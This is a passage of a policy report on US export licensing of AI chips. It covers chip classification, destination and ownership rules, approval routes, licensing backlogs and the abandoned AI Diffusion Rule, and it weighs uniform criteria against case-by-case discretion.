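# Common Criteria for Licensing Exports of AI Chips

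## How the United States licenses exports of AI chips

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones, and factories in Taiwan make them. Since October 2022 the United States has limited who abroad may receive the most powerful of these chips and the servers that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes the limits and decides on licence applications. It works under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The chip controls have changed often. BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) a year after the first version and has revised the controls several times since.

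The eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online text of the provision, gives US foreign policy on "regional stability" as the legal ground for the licence requirement. BIS wants to keep large amounts of computing power from a group of countries, most importantly China, because that power can train AI models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

A licence requirement forbids a given export without permission from BIS. If no provision of the EAR imposes one, the seller may ship without BIS's permission. The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers, in which an item changes hands or changes use inside a foreign country. Here, "export" means all three unless the difference matters.

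### Why US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

An Nvidia GPU can travel from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. US law still applies to it because of how the EAR define their scope.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, is of US origin, or is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled US content. That share is 25 per cent of the item's value for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones. A chip fabricated abroad might meet none of these conditions. The foreign direct product rule can bring such a chip under the regulations because of the tools and know-how used to make it, wherever its parts came from.

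The version for advanced computing has two parts, one of which concerns production. The rule covers a listed chip if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, which can include the software engineers use to design it. It also covers a listed chip if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of specified US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single essential machine that is the direct product of such technology is enough.

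The other half concerns destination. In 2024 the rule covered chips bound for certain groups of countries, or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Today it covers chips bound for anywhere in the world. Being covered makes a chip subject to the EAR but does not by itself mean that its export needs a licence. A GPU shipped from Taiwan to a German-owned data centre in Germany is subject to the EAR, but its destination does not trigger a licence requirement. If the German firm later sells the GPU to a buyer in China, the EAR still applies and the sale needs permission.

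Because the test depends on production tools, it applies to chip designers of any nationality. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance warning of a "high probability" that the design and production of some of China's own advanced chips had required a US licence, and that merely using those chips could bring penalties, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

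### How a chip is classified

The EAR include the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number. AI chips fall under 3A090. Computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain these chips fall under 4A090, so a seller cannot avoid the control by shipping a finished server. Some products fall under other entries for other reasons, such as encrypting data. If they also meet the AI chip criteria, their classification number has the suffix ".z", as in 5A992.z, and the chip controls still apply. The EAR's term for all these products is "advanced computing items".

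Classification under 3A090 depends mainly on a score called total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC stands for multiply–accumulate, which means multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. These steps make up most of the work in an AI model. MAC_TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions of these steps per second. The factor 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and b is the length in bits of the numbers being multiplied. A chip processes short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by b makes its speeds at different lengths comparable.

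Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU from 2024, shows how the calculation goes. Nvidia advertised 20,000 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) at 4-bit precision. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that roughly doubles the speed when at least half of the numbers in the data are zeros. BIS counts only dense data, without the shortcut, so the usable figure is 10,000. Advertised TFLOPS already count multiplication and addition separately, which means that 2 × MAC_TOPS is 10,000 and

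TPP = 10,000 × 4 = 40,000.

If a chip supports several bit lengths, its highest score counts, so the B200 scores at least 40,000 on these specifications. Nvidia's 2016 P100, with 19 TFLOPS at 16 bits, scores 304.

A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It catches small chips that fall short of the main threshold but that a buyer could combine in large numbers. The two measures together sort chips into paragraphs of 3A090:

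| Paragraph | A chip falls here if it has | or if it has |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The B200's score is more than eight times the threshold for the first test in the table. For weaker chips, the area can determine which paragraph applies, if any. A chip that scores 2,000 with an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. With the same score, a chip of 500 square millimetres has a density of 4 and falls under 3A090.b, while one of 800 has a density of 2.5 and falls under neither. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, when a company sells it separately.

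Exporters normally classify their own products. A company in doubt can ask BIS to formally classify up to six items at a time by submitting their technical specifications. One large exception applies when a factory or packaging company exports certain advanced logic chips that another firm designed. BIS presumes that these are 3A090.a chips for data centres unless the exporter overcomes the presumption. The rules for overcoming it rely partly on a list of designers that BIS has approved.

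### Destination, owner, use and exceptions

After identifying the item, the exporter checks the destination's country groups, which determine whether an AI chip needs a licence to go there. The EAR sort countries into these lettered groups, and one country can belong to several. The A groups contain US partners, and the D groups contain countries of concern. D:1 covers national security, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

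The exporter must then check the customer. BIS considers the address and the ultimate parent of the end user, the party that will use the chips. Otherwise, a Chinese company could buy chips freely through a subsidiary in a country with no licence requirement. The exporter must also check the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that may not receive specified items without a licence.

A chip's intended use can trigger a licence requirement even when its destination and owner do not, for example if it will be used in weapons of mass destruction or by military intelligence services of certain countries. Renting out computing power was long a gap in these rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export.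 A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import. Since November 2026, chips have required a licence if they are for data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.

Controls on use generally bind an exporter who has "knowledge" of the use, which under the EAR includes having reason to know of it or being aware that it is highly probable. If a customer refuses to disclose where its parent company is located, the exporter has to resolve that warning sign before shipping. Morgan Lewis describe a July 2025 settlement in which an exporter paid a corporate penalty of $140 million for violations that BIS based on this wider meaning of knowledge. Other parts of the system are stricter. For example, an exporter who ships to a party on the Entity List without the required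 licence is liable regardless of what it knew.

An exporter that appears to need a licence may still qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without an individual licence if the transaction meets listed conditions. For example, the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in January 2025 that private companies may use the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception to receive controlled items for development, production or storage before delivery to customers outside Macau and D:5. Without this exception, a server assembler would need a licence just to build machines for an unproblematic buyer.

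As of December 2026, advanced computing items need a licence to go to Macau, any country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the last five because of the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips to a person, place or use that it has not authorised. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while BIS collects comments. In those five countries, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States needs no licence if the exporter files the required reports. A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau needs a licence wherever it is located. For the United Arab Emirates, a July 2026 rule lets named organisations, called approved entities, receive specified items without a licence.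 Most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is gone, including its worldwide licence requirement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

### How the government reviews an application

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* requires the applicant for an export from the United States to be a person in the United States, usually the exporter. For a reexport, a foreign company may also apply. The applicant files electronically and must name every party to the transaction. Before applying, a company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a licence is likely, but a favourable opinion does not commit BIS to granting one.

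Each licence requirement comes with a review policy, which sets BIS's starting position on applications. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant shows why the case deserves an exception. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs the facts of the transaction with no presumption either way, which gives officials the most discretion and makes the outcome hardest for applicants to predict.

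The review policy can matter more than the licence requirement, since a presumption of denial comes close to a ban. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still required a licence, but sales that had been nearly hopeless became possible. The same rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned and other D:5-owned users elsewhere. A Chinese company could therefore face a milder review for a chip delivered in China than for the same chip delivered to its subsidiary abroad.

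Under Executive Order 12981, issued in 1995, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review licence applications alongside BIS. If they disagree with Commerce or with each other, the case goes to an interagency committee, and a department that loses there can appeal to more senior bodies and finally to the president. Bodies other than BIS can also take the lead in making the rules. BIS's announcement of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on security. The 1995 order does not include the Treasury in ordinary licence review.

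BIS keeps information about individual licence applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary who heads BIS approves its release. A company that waits months for a licence usually cannot find out whether a competitor with a similar project waited as long or accepted the same conditions.

### Fragmentation

In this report, fragmentation means treating similar exports under different criteria, conditions or timetables. For example, two new data centres in Malaysia might each order 5,000 B200 chips and have the same security measures and the same kinds of customers, none of them Chinese. The first belongs to a company whose parent is in Texas, and the second to one whose parent is in Japan. The exporter supplying the first can ship without a licence if it files the required reports, but the exporter supplying the second has to apply for a licence, wait for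 the departments to review the case, and accept whatever conditions BIS attaches.

A regulator worried about diversion could reasonably make this distinction, because US authorities can investigate and punish a company in Texas more easily than one in Tokyo. But the exemption depends on where the headquarters is and on the exporter's reports, so the Japanese-owned data centre cannot qualify for the same treatment by improving its security.

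## The separate approval routes and the case for common criteria

The suppliers of the Texan-owned and Japanese-owned data centres in Malaysia use different legal routes to make the same delivery. As of December 2026, the United States has several other routes for approving AI chip exports, which differ in who decides and how much outsiders can see. These include letters to single companies, because the Commerce Department has used such letters both to impose licence requirements and to exempt chosen parties.

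| Route | Who decides | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence requirement, or an exception to it | The exporter, by checking the transaction against the rules | The conditions | Any reports the exporter must file with BIS |
| Individual licence | BIS, with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy | The review policy | The application, BIS's reasons and the conditions it attaches |
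| Validated end user | A committee of several departments | The customer's name and the items it may receive | The customer's application and security plans |
| Approved entity in the United Arab Emirates | BIS, by rule | The names and the items | The government's files on each organisation |
| Bilateral deal | The White House and Commerce, with the other government | Announcements, sometimes with quantities | Most security and reporting conditions |
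| Letter to one company | Commerce | Nothing, unless the company or Commerce discloses it | The letter and the evidence behind it |

A validated end user is a customer that officials have vetted in advance, so it can receive listed items without a licence for each shipment, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS can withdraw the status, as it did for companies in China in September 2025.

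One project may pass through several of these routes. A bilateral deal does not itself authorise chip exports, so BIS must still grant a licence or change its rules. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman described how this happened in the Gulf. President Trump's visit in May 2025 produced a round of AI agreements, and on 19 November Commerce authorised exports to HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The July 2026 rule then exempted G42 from needing further licences. HUMAIN did not get the same exemption because the rule covers only the Emirates.

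### Letters to a single company

BIS usually creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule that binds every exporter. Several provisions of the EAR also let it tell a particular company that specific exports need a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter binds only the recipient and takes effect without public comment. A rival with an equivalent product can keep shipping until it gets its own letter or BIS publishes a rule.

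The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this power in April 2025 to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits for China. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 includes the H20 restriction among the bureau's achievements but omits it from the list of regulatory changes.

Commerce first applied such a letter to AI models on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed one to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to two of those models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a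 way around Fable's safeguards. It said that a demonstration it had examined turned up only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Because the company could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, it disabled both models for everyone.

The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce lifted the limits on both models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026).

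The letter's legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce relied partly on a provision about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied the requirement to every foreign person. Commerce also treated access over a network as an export, contrary to BIS's own published opinions. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The same provision covers any item subject to the EAR, so Commerce could send a similar letter to a chip maker or a server supplier.

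### Delay, backlog and staffing

BIS must decide an application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days, though the clock stops in some circumstances, such as while an applicant answers questions. BIS reports that it processed about 30,500 applications for all kinds of goods in 2025, in an average of 62 days. It gives an average of 60 days for 2024. In fiscal 2023, it processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days. Nearly all of the increase therefore came before the administration changed in January 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed BIS's current leadership in a July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that compared only the 2023 and 2025 averages.

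The average may still understate the recent problem, since it covers only applications that BIS has closed. Exporters report much longer waits in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 exporters that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, conducted between January and March 2026. In it, 56 per cent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22 per cent reported averages within the 90-day limit. More than half had lost business because of delays. The sample is small, about two-thirds of the firms are in semiconductors, and CSIS recruited them through trade associations that want faster licensing, so firms with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Another industry survey, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), found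 that in August 2026 some companies had applications that had been pending for one to two years. Most respondents said that comparable licences used to take one to three months.

Part of the backlog began with a deliberate pause. *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications* (2025), by the law firm Buchanan, reports that licensing officers confirmed they had orders to "hold without action" all new applications filed after 5 February 2025. BIS resumed some work late that month, but *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg News story published in Transport Topics in April 2026, includes evidence that the pause was still in force in March 2025. A 43-day government shutdown followed in the last quarter of the year. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number of licences processed fell by roughly 25 per cent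 in 2025, while a person who defended the bureau said applications fell by 15 per cent. If both figures are right, processing fell faster than applications did.

BIS also has fewer staff. Its headcount has fallen by 101, or 19 per cent, since 2024, according to federal personnel figures in the same story. Export Administration, the unit that handles licences, has lost nearly a fifth of its staff, including at least 15 licensing officers. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the unit had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, even though the United States created the chip controls and greatly extended those on Russia in that time. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247 over the same period. BIS received a 23 per cent budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement.

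Senior officials have meanwhile become more involved in individual cases. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. The bureau handles more than a hundred a day, and Kessler's predecessors rarely intervened. The bureau's defender denied that closer control had caused a backlog. BIS presents the change as an end to "rubber-stamping". It counts more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List under President Biden, and 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Some of the slowdown therefore comes from scrutiny that the administration wants, but this scrutiny cannot explain slow decisions on routine sales.

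Political approval of a project has not guaranteed a prompt licence. Nvidia said on 14 July 2025 that the government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 in China, and Lutnick confirmed that sales would go ahead. In August BIS had still issued none, according to a Reuters story in Maritime Professional. In Marine Link's version of the story, one US official called the licensing backlog the longest in more than three decades. In the Gulf, six months passed between the May 2025 agreements and the November authorisations.

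Other cases moved quickly. Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals of exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records do not confirm that any of the chips arrived. BIS processed these large orders while routine applications waited, so the delays reflected its priorities as well as a shortage of staff.

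### The case for uniform criteria

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned early about separate routes. It appeared in May, days before the administration abandoned that worldwide licensing scheme, and favoured a simpler scheme that would still sort countries into tiers. Without a global framework, it argued, officials who sought leverage through bilateral deals would face "dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions" that they lacked the capacity to handle. The result would be either lopsided deals or a logjam that cut off exports by accident. The paper cited an earlier case in which the Biden administration took months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and G42, and both sides grew frustrated as they waited for licences.

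The logjam Carnegie predicted did occur, but largely for other reasons. The prediction assumed a worldwide licence requirement from which each government would have to negotiate an exemption. Washington never imposed one, and most allied buyers still need no licence. BIS's account of 2025 lists technology partnerships with only two governments, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The bureau also processed fewer licences for firearms and fracking equipment, which had nothing to do with chip diplomacy. Carnegie was right about the bureau's limited capacity, which would also constrain a uniform system if it required many licences.

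The Middle East Institute memo makes a different argument, based on companies' need to plan. Commerce made its November 2025 approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Soliman asked for the requirements to be published so that chip makers and data-centre operators would know what to build and every trusted partner would work to the same standard. He also asked for a standard timeline from approval to delivery, because AI chips lose much of their value when the next generation arrives, and opening a data centre a year late with last year's chips wastes part of the investment. Soliman favours more exports to the Gulf, but someone who wanted fewer could also ask for the requirements to be published, since outsiders cannot judge whether unpublished requirements are strict enough.

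Governments also need to plan, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that US policy changes too often for partners in the chip supply chain, such as Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, to do so with confidence. It also links this unpredictability to the growth of "sovereign AI" programmes, in which countries build systems they control themselves. The Anthropic letter gave countries a concrete reason to build their own. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

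Unclear criteria can also let chips through. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that exports of advanced chips to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent need a licence, wherever that company is. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad without licences for about 18 months before that. Trump officials dispute that the gap existed. If officials and exporters could disagree for so long about whether a sale needed a licence, the rule was too unclear to enforce evenly.

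### The case for discretion

Discretion has advantages, and its defenders most often cite bargaining power. Even the Carnegie Endowment paper, which favoured a general framework, recommended that Washington drive a hard bargain with the Gulf states, for instance by asking them to stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors. It also advised against specifying exactly what a country must do to earn better access. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS's under secretary in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that confidential, case-by-case conditions for the Gulf were more stringent than the country-wide caps they replaced. That may be true, but nobody outside the government can check because the conditions are confidential.

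Uniform criteria would weaken this leverage if every customer that passed a published security test had a right to chips, because U.S. officials could no longer ask for anything else. If the test were only a minimum, officials could publish it and still bargain over investment or tariffs. Soliman's request for published requirements fits either version.

A second advantage is speed. If intelligence agencies learn that a buyer in Thailand is a front for a Chinese military laboratory, BIS needs to stop the delivery within days. The June letter to Anthropic took effect within hours. Acting this fast also has a drawback, since the letter cut off every user of two models over a concern that Commerce considered settled less than three weeks later.

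Officials do not always use their power to act quickly. In November 2026, Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) reported in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that Commerce had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. According to Warren's letter, BIS made no additions to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, and reportedly refused to add more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Case-by-case review also does not always use all the information the government has. GAO found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information, and that it sometimes removed licence conditions without consulting the departments that had agreed to them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent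 with standard licence terms.

BIS can publish rules quickly by issuing an interim final rule that takes effect at once, as it did in November 2026. After the Anthropic letter, Mayer Brown also suggested a temporary entry on the Commerce Control List, with technical thresholds that every developer could see. Neither would suit a warning about one buyer, where publication might expose the source. That is the best argument for keeping letters, and it justifies them as emergency measures that BIS later withdraws or turns into rules.

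The third objection is that companies will design around whatever BIS publishes. Nvidia, for example, built the H20 to fit under the published limits, and BIS then judged it too capable. Quantity limits invite the same behaviour. Under the abandoned 2025 scheme, a company in most countries could have received the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence, and Carnegie's paper warned that a buyer could set up several shell organisations and collect an allowance for each.

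The objection is weaker for some criteria than for others. Performance scores and chip counts are proxies for what officials care about, so a company can meet the number and still defeat its purpose. A requirement to control who enters a server room is closer to the purpose itself, and a company that changes its building to comply has done what the government wanted. By this reasoning, publishing performance thresholds is riskier than publishing security conditions, yet BIS already publishes its thresholds while the security conditions in the Gulf approvals remain secret.

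### Which costs come from criteria and which from slow review

Most of the measured delay comes from the way BIS handles applications. The 2025 pause, the shutdown, the loss of licensing officers and the extra sign-offs would have slowed decisions under any criteria. CSIS similarly concluded that the problems are primarily administrative and solvable under existing law. Common criteria could even lengthen the queue if they required licences for exports that now need none.

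Other problems would remain even if BIS decided every case in a week. The Japanese-owned data centre would still need a licence, while its Texan-owned neighbour would not. HUMAIN and G42 would still be on different routes, and a company that received a letter would still face limits that its competitors did not. More licensing officers would not have removed the uncertainty over Chinese subsidiaries abroad. These problems come from the criteria, or from officials' failure to state them. Analysts have measured them far less well than the delays. The surveys record days and lost sales, but nobody has published a comparison of the conditions that similar projects received.

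Some delay has both causes. Several exporters told CSIS that applications for China had reached the final stage of review and then waited for policy guidance from BIS's leaders. The median review time was 210 days for the 20 firms that named China as a main market and 135 days for the seven that did not. With so few firms, the gap is only suggestive, and cases involving China may be harder. But hiring more officers at BIS would not move an application that is waiting for a policy decision. Clear criteria would help here, and they would also let career staff settle routine cases if senior officials were willing to give up their vetoes.

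Secrecy about pending cases is harder on smaller companies, which are less able to afford lawyers with personal connections at BIS. Some firms told CSIS that they had hired such lawyers just to learn the status of an application. According to the Bloomberg story in Transport Topics, Kessler told companies that complained of delays to call him to have a licence approved. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would require Commerce to tell applicants why it has not yet reached a decision. The BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026, a bill before Congress, would require regular figures on processing times and on applications that BIS has put on hold. Either measure would make delays easier to see without changing who qualifies for a chip.

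## Two attempts at a single worldwide rule

The US government has twice drafted worldwide criteria for AI chip exports. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last week in office, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department then drafted its own worldwide scheme, but withdrew it about a week after it became public in March 2026. No exporter had to follow either one, so there is no evidence of how they would have worked. But they do show which criteria officials were willing to fix in advance and which they preferred to negotiate.

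### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

Earlier chip controls covered countries of concern and companies with parents in D:5 or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, and for servers containing them, to every country. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in places without controls, and BIS wanted to be able to see such sales and attach conditions to them. It also reasoned that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, and it wanted those clusters in places with a low risk of theft or diversion.

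BIS required a licence for exports worldwide but waived it for the sales it considered least risky. The terms depended on which of three groups a country belonged to.

The most favoured group consisted of the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 12 European countries: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. A company located in any of these 19 countries could buy any number of chips without a licence if its headquarters and ultimate parent were also in the group. It had to certify once that it would not, without BIS's permission, pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. For this purpose, a frontier model was one that was trained with at least 10^26 operations and whose developer had not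 published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The rule also required a licence to export these weights.

BIS kept its strict rules and the presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, including China. All other countries fell into a middle group that included Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the group at about 120 countries.

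BIS set the middle group's limits in TPP. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. Each buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, before the exporter had to apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, over 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse. Applicants had to attach a firm purchase order, which made it harder to reserve part of the cap for chips that nobody had ordered. If a government gave Washington sufficient assurances that it would protect the chips, BIS could raise that country's cap by up to 100 per cent.

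Large buyers could avoid the national cap by becoming validated end users, either national or universal. Companies from any country outside D:5 and Macau could apply for the national status, which gave each company a separate allowance in each country where it held the status. The allowance rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 1.58 billion (100,000) at the end of that year and 5.06 billion (320,000) in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size it expected frontier training to need.

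Only companies from the United States and the partner countries could apply for the universal version. With a single authorisation, such a company could build data centres anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, but it could put no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the partner group, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as Brazil. Both kinds of validated end user also had to meet the rule's security requirements.

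Because these limits were percentages, they allowed larger companies more chips. A company with 100,000 H100s could have placed 7,000 in Brazil, while a company with two million could have placed 140,000. Only the larger company could have built a major data centre there under its universal status, even though the same percentage applied to both.

### An order for 100,000 chips

Suppose a Polish cloud company had wanted 100,000 H100s, or about 1.58 billion TPP, for a data centre near Warsaw. The exception for small orders would not have helped, since at 1,700 chips a year the company would have needed almost 59 years to buy them all.

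Ordinary licences could have covered at most half of the order, and only if BIS had licensed no chips for anyone else in Poland. If the Polish government had given assurances and BIS had doubled the cap, the limit would have risen to 1.58 billion TPP. That was just enough for the order, which would have used up Poland's whole allowance through 2027. The company could not have obtained the assurances itself and could only have had the exporter request a higher cap in the licence application and name the Polish officials for BIS to contact.

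National validated end-user status suited the order much better. Its allowance for the last quarter of 2025 was 1,582.5 million TPP, which would have covered all 100,000 chips without using any of the national cap. In return, the company would have had to pass a review by several departments and accept the security requirements. BIS intended this incentive, writing that the low national caps would encourage companies to qualify.

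The company could also have rented the chips from an American cloud provider with universal status, which could have built the data centre near Warsaw. To stay within the 7 per cent limit, however, the provider would have needed the equivalent of more than 1.4 million H100s worldwide, and few companies could have approached that total in 2025.

Another possibility was for the Polish company to build a data centre in Germany. It could not have used the exception for partner countries, because its parent was outside the group. But BIS presumed approval for licence applications from users "headquartered or located" in a partner country, and that wording appears to cover a Polish-owned data centre in Germany. The rule placed no new restrictions on the company if it only wanted to use advanced AI models over the internet.

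The company could have worked all of this out from the published text before ordering a single chip.

### Objections to the rule

Industry's main complaint was that the caps would cost American companies sales and push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Nvidia called the rule "misguided" on the day it came out. According to TechTarget's *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*, Senator Ted Cruz said at a Senate hearing in May 2025 that US companies' ability to sell their AI products worldwide was a critical measure of success in the AI race.

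BIS had anticipated the complaint in the rule itself, pointing out that partner countries kept almost unlimited access, that small orders were exempt, and that the controls would not affect the great majority of AI technology. This is a good answer for most buyers, but not for the ones the caps targeted, who wanted to own very large clusters outside the partner countries. Whether they would have turned to China depends on whether Chinese firms could have supplied tens of thousands of comparable chips.

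Allied governments objected to the list of partners, which included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out countries such as Poland and Portugal. In a joint statement on the day the rule appeared, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division also fitted badly with the EU's single market, where goods normally move between members without export checks.

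To decide whether to exempt a country from the rule's precise caps on chips, BIS asked whether its government had taken measures to prevent diversion, and whether its economy would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies. These tests are reasonable, but BIS published no thresholds for them and no findings on individual countries. A Polish official could not have learned from the rule which test Poland had failed or what would change the result.

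Another objection was that the rule was too complex. Commerce officials under President Trump called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and it was indeed hard to follow. An exporter had to know the buyer's location, its ultimate parent, its purchases from other suppliers that year and how much of the national cap was left. The text was also unclear about how to count towards the cap. It set one total for 2025 to 2027, but BIS was to add up the chips licensed "in a given calendar year". BIS still expected the paperwork to be modest. It estimated that the rule would add about 800 submissions, which is small beside the bureau's total caseload, but the estimate depended on most buyers using the exceptions.

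The Carnegie Endowment's worry about buyers using shell organisations to collect several small-order allowances was harder to answer. BIS barred exporters from using the exception to sell through distributors and required each buyer to certify how much it had already received. It also required notice of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. These checks would have shown BIS that many small buyers were active in one country, but an investigator would still have had to find out whether they had the same owner.

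Some of the rule's supporters cared more about the security requirements than the caps. In July 2025 a group of senators asked the administration to keep "robust security guardrails on overseas data centers", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They warned that foreign subsidies were tempting companies to move much of their AI infrastructure abroad. The requirement that American companies keep half of their computing power at home addressed this directly. A scheme that only vetted customers would not include that requirement, because it had little to do with whether a particular foreign buyer was trustworthy.

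### Eighteen months without enforcement

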